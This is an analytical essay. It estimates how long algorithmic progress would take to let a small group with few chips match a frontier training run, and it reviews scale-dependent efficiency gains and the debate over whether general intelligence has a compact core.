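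The trend still helps show how large a single insight would have to be. A 2,500-fold gain equals about seven years of progress at threefold a year, or a little over three years at tenfold. One idea that produced such a gain would have to match several years of the entire field's work, most of which went into data and engineering. No recorded compute multiplier comes close, except possibly the Transformer, whose value depends on the size of the training run.

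But the record contains only the methods that people found and adopted, nearly all of them improvements to neural networks that learn from large collections of examples. We can't use it to set an upper limit on the gains from a different kind of method. Byrnes, who expects such a method to replace LLMs eventually, even finds some support in the slow progress. He argues that if researchers gained less than tenfold from years of refining the Transformer, then most of its value was there almost from the start, and the discoverers of the next big idea might not need thousands of engineers to get most of the benefit. He admits that the analogy is weak. It also leaves out data, the largest factor in his own account of nanochat, which he can do only because he expects the new method to need hardly any.

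## Whether the savings hold on small budgets

A training method that cuts the compute for a large run a hundredfold may cut it only fourfold for a small one. Published rates of progress mostly use a single number for each year's improvement, applied equally to a student with one chip and a company with a million. Ho and colleagues, who estimated a sixfold annual gain from 38 tests, acknowledge in an appendix that their method assumes the gain is the same at every scale. If that assumption is wrong, large developers' savings are a poor guide to what a group with sixteen chips could expect.

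### How a gain can grow with compute

A scale-dependent gain is a compute-equivalent gain whose size changes with the amount of compute used. How one arises is easiest to see from the error a language model makes when it predicts text. Part of this error is irreducible, because no predictor could know the next word of every sentence. The rest, the reducible error, shrinks as the developer uses more compute. In experiments it roughly follows a power law, meaning every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion.

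Suppose that an old and a new method do equally well with some amount of compute C0. Beyond that point, reducible error falls as (C/C0)^-a under the old method and as (C/C0)^-b under the new one, and b is larger than a. Let C′ be the compute the new method needs to match what the old method achieves with C. Then

(C′/C0)^-b = (C/C0)^-a

Solving for C′ gives C′/C0 = (C/C0)^(a/b), so the gain is

C/C′ = (C/C0)^(1-a/b)

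If a/b is 0.8 and C0 is 10^16 FLOP, the new method is about 4 times as efficient as the old one at 10^19 FLOP and 100 times as efficient at 10^26. Below 10^16 it is worse, so someone who tried it only on tiny models would reject it. When a and b are equal, the new method can still be better, but by the same factor at every scale.

C in this formula is the old method's compute, so the formula gives the saving for repeating a known result. A developer who instead wants the best model for a fixed compute budget B can now match an old-method run of C0 × (B/C0)^(b/a). In the same example, a group with sixteen H100s and 2×10^23 FLOP a year could match an old-method run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP, a 67-fold gain. A company with the budget of Grok 4, 5×10^26 FLOP, could match one of 2.4×10^29 FLOP, a 470-fold gain. Measured in old-method compute, the company's lead over the group grows from 2,500 times to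 about 18,000 times once both know the method.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues describe the same effect with their own formula, in which capability rises by k for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. They assumed that better methods add a constant to capability and leave k unchanged. If better methods raise k instead, the gain grows with the size of the run. To find out which is true, researchers would have to measure progress separately at several very different budgets, which Ho and colleagues left for later work.

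### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing its modern components with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

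Most of the components mattered little. A newer formula for the network's artificial neurons gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different schedules for slowing down the learning during a run made less than 5 per cent difference. The two largest gains came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range (1.87-fold) and from a better rule for adjusting the parameters (1.67-fold).

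The gains also did not multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced the whole modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017, the total difference was 7.9-fold, but the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55-fold and the measured total was only 1.33-fold. They explain this by saying that an old component performs worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore overestimate the total gain.

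Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, but in small runs they could still explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain. So they tested whether the gains grew with scale by training LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the error level of the first experiment and 29 times as efficient at a stricter level. Extrapolated to the budgets of leading models in 2017, the gain was about 77-fold. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, a ratio of 0.72, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. Later changes to the Transformer hardly affected the exponent.

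The other improvement that depended strongly on scale was the 2022 correction to model size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger networks. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier mistake wasted, without training new models. The two recipes perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but the gap widens at larger budgets. In the first version of the paper, the correction improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets and nearly 10-fold at 2025 budgets. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted so long partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because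 finding it took a series of expensive runs.

The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at 2023 budgets. This is a share of the logarithm of the total, the usual measure when gains multiply. For example, in the first version of the paper, where the share was 89 per cent, the two changes gave a gain of about 2,700-fold and everything else gave 2.6-fold.

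### Thirty million parameters

These results come from very small models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1-405B has about 14,000 times as many. With 40 tokens of text per parameter, training it took about 2×10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget in the paper's first version is 1.3×10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times as much. Extrapolating that far magnifies any error in the exponents. Over five orders of magnitude, a ratio of 0.72 between the exponents multiplies the gain by 25, while a ratio of 0.8 multiplies it by 10.

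The measured exponents depend on details of the experiment. Hoffmann's team got 0.154 for Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The small-scale results also depend on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves reduces the difference between a modern Transformer and an LSTM from 7.9-fold to 5.9-fold, but raises the combined effect of the four later changes from 1.33-fold to 2.7-fold.

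The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers took years to work out how to scale Transformers properly, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. They mention that researchers long thought an older rule for adjusting parameters was much worse for training Transformers than the present one, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Other evidence on architectures is mixed. In a 2021 study of speech models, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. A 2022 study of machine translation found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

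The experiments measure only pretraining error, so they leave out whatever post-training adds. Pretraining error also can't measure the gains from better data, because it depends on which text the model has to predict. I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The gap between the two kinds of network widened within the range tested, and speech models showed the same pattern, but the large totals are extrapolations from tiny models.

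### The Transformer as a test case

The Transformer is the closest known example of the kind of insight that worries designers of hardware monitoring. A single paper introduced it, and it replaced its predecessor almost everywhere. In a tiny training run, it would have given an eightfold improvement, which is very good but far from enough to overturn an industry. At the budgets of its time, the improvement was between 20-fold and 90-fold, depending on the study.

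The gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers looks much larger at today's budgets, reaching about 10,000-fold at 5×10^26 FLOP if the fitted curves hold that far. If only a small group had thought of the Transformer, and xAI had used an LSTM for a run of Grok 4's size, the group could have matched the result with about 5×10^22 FLOP, which is three months' work for sixteen H100s. This extrapolation is far too long to rely on, and companies might never have paid for such enormous LSTMs. Still, one known idea may have been enough for a small group to match a much larger company, if everyone else had kept scaling the old method without finding it.

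*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, considers a world in which nobody discovered the Transformer. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps with a 100-fold saving where a good one would have given 1,000-fold. A developer with a lot of compute could hardly fail to notice. For this kind of insight, the saving becomes large enough to help a small group only at the budgets where a large company would most easily see it.

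Large developers also got the most from the Transformer once everyone had it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers with the largest budgets, while the improvement for small developers was closer to what they gained from better hardware. They point out that improvements to conventional computer algorithms also tend to save more computation on larger problems. If the next architecture behaves like the Transformer, it will widen the gap between a small group and its richer rivals, unless the group can keep it secret.

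### Progress with the budget held fixed

Forethought used the paper's first version to work out how much slower progress would have been if nobody had increased their compute. Along the frontier, the rising line of budgets that leading developers actually used, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, which is a doubling about every seven months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP it was about 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Even this was mostly the Transformer. Interpolating between the paper's estimates, the Transformer alone accounts for around 50-fold at that budget. This leaves threefold for everything else in eight years, or about 15 per cent a year. (The paper's first version also gives a much lower figure, 20-fold over a decade, for progress at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody should treat 155 as exact.)

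The difference arises because an improvement that depends on scale can look like continuous progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ever larger Transformers of the same design. The developer's methods appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gain from switching to Transformers grows with each larger run, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

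However, the small group has much more than 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform that many operations in under three minutes. In a year they could perform 2×10^23 FLOP, which is the budget that the paper's first version uses as the 2025 frontier (its trend line runs through notable models in general and lies far below the largest). That is plenty of compute to benefit from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, but xAI benefited from both when it trained Grok 4, so they don't narrow the 2,500-fold gap. To close it, the group needs improvements made since then, and on a fixed budget it can't get more out of old ideas by running them at a larger scale.

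Some evidence points to faster progress at small budgets than this suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this gain doesn't include the switch to that architecture. The paper attributes the whole fall to better methods, which would mean they improved about 2.5-fold a year in runs that a university could afford. But training time also falls when chips get faster or spend less time idle. Excluding those two effects, Byrnes's rough breakdown puts nanochat's improvement on GPT-2 at only about 1.7-fold a year.

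### Experts, rewards and filtered data

Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a gain of at most twofold at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but the larger estimate is for the smaller budget, so the two are hard to combine. Forethought says it is unclear which study has the right exponent for that growth. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post presenting the Gundlach paper, reads another study as showing 3- to 6-fold gains. The models have to train on several times as much text for each parameter in use, and comparisons that don't allow for this miss part of the benefit.

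If these higher estimates are right, the small group can save more than the twofold figure suggests, since its annual budget exceeds both budgets in those studies. But mixture-of-experts designs are public and large developers already use them, so they are unlikely to give the group a secret advantage.

The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage produced the reasoning models that have made the largest recent advances. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, because a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from, and because small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Nobody has measured the gain at different budgets. An experiment would be hard to design, since reinforcement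 learning comes after many other training stages, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in training, for which there is no agreed test.

Data filtering, by contrast, may help more on small budgets than on large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, another study that Forethought cites, claims that removing poor text from the training data helps at small budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. That would help explain why careful data selection did so much for nanochat. It would also give the small group an advantage that a large company couldn't use, although filtering alone saves far less than 2,500-fold. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the best was about ten times as efficient as its predecessors and most of the commonly used ones were within a factor of three of each other.

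### What researchers would find if compute stopped growing

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case. Economists who study AI progress usually assume that capability C is the quality of the methods A multiplied by the training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues replace this with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better methods help only up to the level that the available compute can exploit. Suppose that T is 100 units. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. Capability stays at T squared until someone gets more chips. In such a world a small group could make any number of discoveries and still not get past the limit set by its hardware.

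The model is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for why the large gains have favoured large budgets. Compute was growing throughout the period, so developers had much more reason to look for methods that work well at scale than for methods that don't need it. If this explanation is right, the pattern reflects the incentives of the 2010s and early 2020s more than any property of learning algorithms. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

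I find this explanation plausible for part of the pattern. Researchers tested many of the small improvements made to Transformers since 2017 on modest budgets, where the improvements also added up to little. But these researchers were still looking for changes that would help in large runs. Thousands of researchers working for years under a hard limit of sixteen chips would be new, and an international ban on large training runs would create that situation for anyone who kept working.

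### Years to close the gap

The rates are easiest to compare by how long each would take to produce the 2,500-fold saving that a group with sixteen H100s needs, or the 40-fold saving needed with 1,000.

The table assumes that the rate stays constant, that it applies in full at the group's own budget, and that the group can use every improvement as soon as anyone makes it. It leaves out the year of the training run and any improvement in chips. The target is fixed at Grok 4's level, and the starting point is the methods xAI had in 2025.

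| Rate of progress | Basis | Years to 2,500-fold | Years to 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold a year | MIRI's weighted average for catch-up progress | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 16-fold a year | MIRI's median for the same | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold a year | Long-run trend in prediction error | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Halving every 13 months | Forethought, at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 30 per cent a year | Byrnes, learning algorithms since 2018 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

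The top two rows are the easiest to test. If we count from the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, they imply that someone should be able to match it with 2×10^23 FLOP in 2027 or 2028. But these are rates of catch-up progress, which includes the benefits of distillation, so a group with no large model to distill from should expect slower progress.

The bottom row is too pessimistic because Byrnes's 30 per cent leaves out data and post-training. The 13-month row also leaves out most of that, and it includes the Transformer, which no one can discover again. At Nanochat's rate of 1.7-fold a year, the gap would close in about fifteen years. For a group with public methods and public data but no large model to copy, seven to fifteen years seems the most reasonable estimate from the record, though I'm not very confident in either end of that range.

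In each of these rows, the group could wait for other people to publish the insights it needs instead of having its own, provided they kept publishing. An agreement that slowed research would lengthen the wait in every row.

### A different curve

All the rates in the table come from one family of methods, and the recent ones almost all come from Transformers that predict text. A new kind of method might have a different curve of error against compute. Its error at 10^20 FLOP could be far below the Transformer's, or could fall much faster as compute increases, or the method could need so little compute that there would be no reason to plot a curve.

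Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to need very little compute to go from random starting values to human-level general intelligence. If he is right, the small improvements to LLMs are almost no evidence of how much compute a group could save by abandoning LLMs. The researchers would also learn faster, since they could test an idea in days rather than the months a large developer needs.

Two commenters on LessWrong drew opposite conclusions from the Gundlach paper. One argued that if two changes produced 91 per cent of the gains (the first version's figure for 2025 budgets), nobody can know what a third would do. The other replied that the remaining improvements were small and perhaps already facing diminishing returns, so better methods without more hardware would give "an intelligence damp squib". Both views are reasonable, because the evidence covers only two changes. A third commenter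 thought that new architectures might change this, but that the paper was evidence they too would need a lot of compute to show an advantage.

The two large steps on record both favoured large budgets, which gives some support to the third commenter's inference that the next one will too. This evidence is weak, because both steps happened within the same family and while compute was growing quickly. Forethought makes the related point that different budgets may in future make different sets of methods worth finding, so the number of discoveries available at one scale is a poor guide to the number at another. There may be neglected methods that would help a small group on a small budget, but methods that only become useful at 10^27 FLOP would be out of its reach.

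So the objection shows that the table isn't a lower limit on how long a small group would need, but it doesn't make a short time likely. Nobody can find a curve that starts low enough for sixteen chips unless one exists, and Byrnes's main reason for thinking one does is the human brain, which learns from far less data than any LLM.

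## Whether general intelligence has a compact core

People who think a small group could build superintelligence often believe that intelligence has a "secret sauce", or more neutrally a compact core, which is a short, general learning principle that accounts for most of it. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on the dispute, describes believers as thinking that progress comes in lumps and that intelligence is simple and understandable. "Simple" has several meanings, and the differences between them matter a great deal for a group with sixteen chips.

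### Short, cheap and easy to find

A principle of general intelligence may be simple in that it fits in a few pages, that training a system with it takes little compute, or that researchers could find it without enormous effort. A few people could program a short principle, and one careless email could spread it around the world. But they would first have to find it, and they could evade inspectors who monitor chips only if training took little compute.

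Large language models take little code to write but are expensive to train. Karpathy, who created nanochat, also wrote an older program called nanoGPT, which defines a Transformer in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. That count excludes the underlying software library, but another of his teaching programs implements the library's central procedure, backpropagation, which traces an error back to individual parameters, in only about 100 lines. Training a network a thousand times as large requires changing a few settings and spreading the work over many chips, which is hard engineering but involves no new principle. It also takes more compute, because compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text, not on the length of the program.

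An extreme case is the method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. To predict how a string of data x will continue, it considers every computer program whose output begins with x, and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(-length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next symbol is *a* is then proportional to M(x*a*), so short explanations count for more than long ones. Given enough data, the method learns any pattern that a computer could generate. The method can be written in one line, but no computer can run it in full, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce the right output. A short recipe for learning almost anything has existed for about sixty years, but a small group would need one that also runs on real hardware.

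Mathematical proofs can be short and easy to check but very hard to find. In 1992 Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether two ways of measuring the complexity of a yes-or-no function always roughly agree. Computer scientists worked on this problem, the sensitivity conjecture, for 27 years, until Hao Huang settled it in 2019 with an argument about two pages long. A learning principle could likewise be short and easy to use once someone has found it, but take decades to find.

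### Brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes (2025) argues in detail for a compact core in *Foom & Doom 1*. The subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an old scenario in which a small team with little hardware builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes thinks this scenario is roughly right, though he says most AI safety researchers now consider it very unlikely or already refuted.

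He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and thinks developers make up for the lack with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He counts a system as generally intelligent only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion of annual revenue with no human help. He believes LLMs will never manage this, but doesn't argue for it. The case for a compact core doesn't depend on that belief, since a method that needs far less compute and engineering might exist even if LLMs do become superintelligent.

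Byrnes thinks the core is fairly short and needs very little computing power, and guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system. But he doesn't think the core is easy to find. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and he guesses that the new kind of AI is another 5 to 25 years away.

His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex looks like one learning circuit, repeated many times. The brain's whole design has to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with the same brain design, people learned farming, science and spaceflight, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.

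### One circuit, repeated

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which people need for language, planning and much of perception. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers that have their own cell types and connections. He concludes that it runs more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. One region handles vision and another language largely because different signals reach them. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed a version of this idea, now called cortical uniformity, in 1978.

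Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022) extends the hypothesis to other structures, including the striatum and cerebellum, and estimates that over 90 per cent of the brain by volume exists only to learn from scratch. He calls these parts the learning subsystem. The rest, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the steering subsystem, which in his theory supplies innate drives and reactions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the learning subsystem produces little of use at birth but keeps finding patterns, then more abstract patterns among those.

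Some of the best evidence for uniformity comes from rewired animals. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use that region to see.

But the new visual maps were less orderly than normal ones, so the region was not a completely blank sheet. Anatomists have also known for more than a century that the cortex varies from place to place. The layer that receives most incoming signals is thick in the main visual area and almost absent in the main motor area. An engineer who copied the average circuit everywhere might build a system that worked badly.

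Byrnes can accept much of this, since he says only that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform. Engineers often design image-processing networks to check for the same small patterns all over a picture. This built-in structure helps, but the networks still have to learn what a cat looks like. A cortex could likewise have different settings in different regions and use one learning rule throughout.

Innate behaviour is more of a problem. Newborn babies prefer to look at faces, and many animals can walk within hours of birth. Byrnes would assign these behaviours to the steering subsystem, but that subsystem could take up only a tenth of the brain's volume and still account for most of the complexity of the brain's design. A system with an excellent learning rule and badly chosen drives might never learn anything useful.

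In an email conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone was exploring both views at once. He hoped researchers could break the brain down into a list of computations of a "reasonable" size. He was also writing an essay with other collaborators that described the brain as having at least one very powerful learning algorithm, roughly a biological equivalent of backpropagation.

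The second picture creates a difficulty for Byrnes, because AI developers have used backpropagation for decades. O'Reilly (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He requires any adequate theory of the cortex to approximate a general-purpose algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence", and nobody can know that about an undiscovered algorithm. If the cortex does run something close to present methods, its core is compact but already known. A small group would have to find its efficiency gains elsewhere, perhaps in the wiring or the drives.

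Byrnes proposes a reasonable test for theories of this kind. If one were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, including founding companies and inventing new sciences. By his account, the dozens of existing theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models. But a theory could have the right learning rule and still fail his test because it lacked the rest of the brain.

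### A genome of 775 megabytes

Byrnes calls the genome "rather small" and gives no figure, but the sum is easy. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each one carries 2 bits of information:

3.1×10^9 letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 775 million bytes

The human genome amounts to 775 megabytes of data. The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B, at two bytes each, take up about a thousand times as much space. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the number of synapses (connections between neurons) at roughly 10^14. That is about one bit of DNA for every 16,000 synapses, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. Experience, chance and general rules of growth must determine nearly all of them.

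The useful part of the genome is smaller still. Only about 1.5 per cent of the letters code for proteins, or 12 megabytes. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves around a tenth of the genome, or some 80 megabytes, which must specify the liver, the skeleton and the rest of the body as well as the brain.

But 80 megabytes is about as much text as a hundred long novels, and some 3,000 times the size of nanoGPT. A genome that size can't specify a mind with billions of individually designed parts, but it could easily specify a brain that relies on thousands of separate tricks. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but that the brain is far more complex.

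A biologist might object that the genome is not a complete description of the brain. It only works inside a cell, whose machinery reads the DNA and builds proteins, and the brain takes shape over months as cells divide, migrate and signal to each other. A short set of growth rules can produce elaborate structure, which is how a spider can build a web without being taught. The cell's machinery probably doesn't add much information, since yeast has much of the same basic machinery and shows no sign of intelligence. Growth is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the design, because the rules work through the chemistry of proteins in water. A programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or work out what the finished circuits do. The equivalent program might be shorter than the DNA or much longer.

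A different objection is that a child does not really start from scratch, because the genome stores the results of the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain. Comparing a childhood with an LLM's pretraining therefore leaves out most of the training. But the size of the genome limits how much evolution can explain, because 80 megabytes can't hold anything like the contents of an LLM. The genome can hold a good learning rule, well-chosen wiring and a set of drives that direct a child's attention. A small group would have to discover these, and they may be hard to discover despite their small size, just as a short password can take years to guess.

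Yudkowsky replies that evolution designs things extremely slowly, so its timescale exaggerates the difficulty for people. By his figures, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, which matches the usual approximation (2 × ln(population) ÷ advantage). A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. He had made the same point in *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue about the arrival of humans in a world where evolution had been the only source of design. The comparison is fair for things that programmers understand, but nobody understands the cortex well enough to design one in a day. Evolution could also test variations on billions of living animals at once.

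### What chimpanzees lack

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated around six million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is 240,000 generations, enough for about 300 mutations of the kind Yudkowsky describes to spread one after another, although many can spread at the same time. Yudkowsky (2008) says in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that the two species share 95 per cent of their genetic material. The other 5 per cent would be about 39 megabytes, and most of it probably has no effect on the brain. A fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference to the animal's abilities.

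In the same essay, Yudkowsky himself describes "a whole bag of design improvements", each making the next more likely, rather than a single trick. He suggests that apes that could model other apes got better at modelling themselves, which helped with language, which led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admits that this is a guess and that fossils can't confirm the order. But his account gives little support to the idea that general intelligence rests on a principle that would fit on a page.

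Humans also have larger brains than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky puts the human cortex at about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal part at about six times, but warns against concluding that extra hardware explains everything. If it did explain most of the difference in intelligence, chimpanzees would already have the core and only lack the hardware to benefit from it. That would favour a short principle, but it would also make it less likely that a group with only sixteen chips could make use of one.

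If new tricks explain most of the difference, the argument from the cortex has a problem, because rats and chimpanzees also have a layered, repetitive cortex. A circuit that humans share with rats can't by itself explain spaceflight, so the core would have to include whatever evolution added later. Byrnes could reply that the additions were minor adjustments that carried an old algorithm over a threshold. Past that threshold, people could talk to each other and pass on what they had learned, which makes it hard to tell how much of their later success is due to the brain.

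### Who learned spaceflight?

Byrnes points out that eight billion people have basically the same brain design. A person who wants to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot can try it and improve rapidly within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project or breeding a new subspecies. He expects a future AI to take up industrial design or robotics in the same way, without new training data or special software for each job.

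But no individual ever learned spaceflight from scratch. Our species spent most of its existence making stone tools with brains much like ours. Yudkowsky argues from this that science and technology can keep advancing without better brains. The same fact also fits the opposite conclusion, that the advances came from something other than the brain, with culture the most obvious candidate.

The economist Robin Hanson defends that view in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He thinks the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Language made knowledge more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. In his account, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then it grows. A small biological difference could therefore have a huge effect without a much better brain design. Hanson explains science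 in the same way, arguing that people had probably tried habits like those of science many times before, but in communities too small to keep them going.

A learner still has to be able to absorb culture. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them signs for years without getting clear evidence of grammar. Hanson's explanation, that chimpanzees fail to fit into human society because most animals refuse to take orders even when they understand them, is therefore not very convincing. Byrnes's example of Nicaraguan Sign Language is also hard to explain by culture alone. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a full language created one with its own grammar after schools brought them together. The children had something that chimpanzees lack, but they needed each other to use it.

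The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a loop in which more know-how favoured bigger brains and better social learning, which produced more know-how. If he is right, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between brain and culture.

This matters less for a small group than it may seem, because its system could read what humanity has already written and would not have to reinvent farming. But a system with the abilities of one person could at first do only one person's work, and it took millions of people to get from stone tools to rockets. To outdo them, the system would need to be far more capable than a human or run as many copies.

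### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky had first argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated again, live, in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attributed the shift to the usual advantage of contrarians.

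Both accepted that insights exist. Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. They disagreed about whether large insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. The wiki page on the secret sauce compares a car, which is a single technology that a company can specialise in, with a city, which is a collection of so many technologies that nobody can invent a better one in a garage. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like the car.

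Hanson lists the reasons that Yudkowsky gave and answers each of them. Apart from chimpanzees, they were:

| Yudkowsky's reason to expect large insights | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor | Clever people may marry each other, abilities may support each other, or brain chemistry may vary; none of this requires a different design |
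| Human reasoning has many specific failings that a better design could avoid | Any mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the failings may do little harm in real decisions |
| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields at once | Science needed enough people and communication, but no change in the brain |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content | They are a small minority, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

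Hanson argued that intelligence covers nearly every mental task, and that most of the value in technology comes from many small innovations. Broadly useful innovations are rare and usually need many small ones to support them. He expected superintelligence to come mainly from a vast store of knowledge and a lot of computing power, with clever architecture as a minor addition. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also cited Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko, the AI system whose design Yudkowsky most admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common sense that people entered by hand.

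Cyc never became a general intelligence. Hanson had allowed that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format, and LLMs are evidence that he did. They learned far more from raw text than anyone had typed into Cyc. Their content is as vast as Hanson expected, but a short program acquired it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky found support for a compact core in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he notes that it was much simpler than its predecessor. Within two years, computer Go had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than any human. But he also suspected that others couldn't easily build the program, because Google had special chips, DeepMind had special expertise, or both. So its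 principle was simple, but putting it into practice may have been expensive and difficult. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that such a program needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all its own experience. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions were better, a commenter credits Hanson on the importance of human content, because the AI systems closest to being useful at that time relied very heavily on imitating people, except for game-playing programs. The same commenter thinks Yudkowsky's model better fits how much developers throw away when they build a new system. Since then, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made LLMs less dependent on imitation, though they are still first trained on trillions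 of words that people wrote.

### The bitter lesson

Both sides can use the conclusion of *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton finds that researchers in one field after another built in their own knowledge of the problem. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and a more general method with far more computation overtook their methods.

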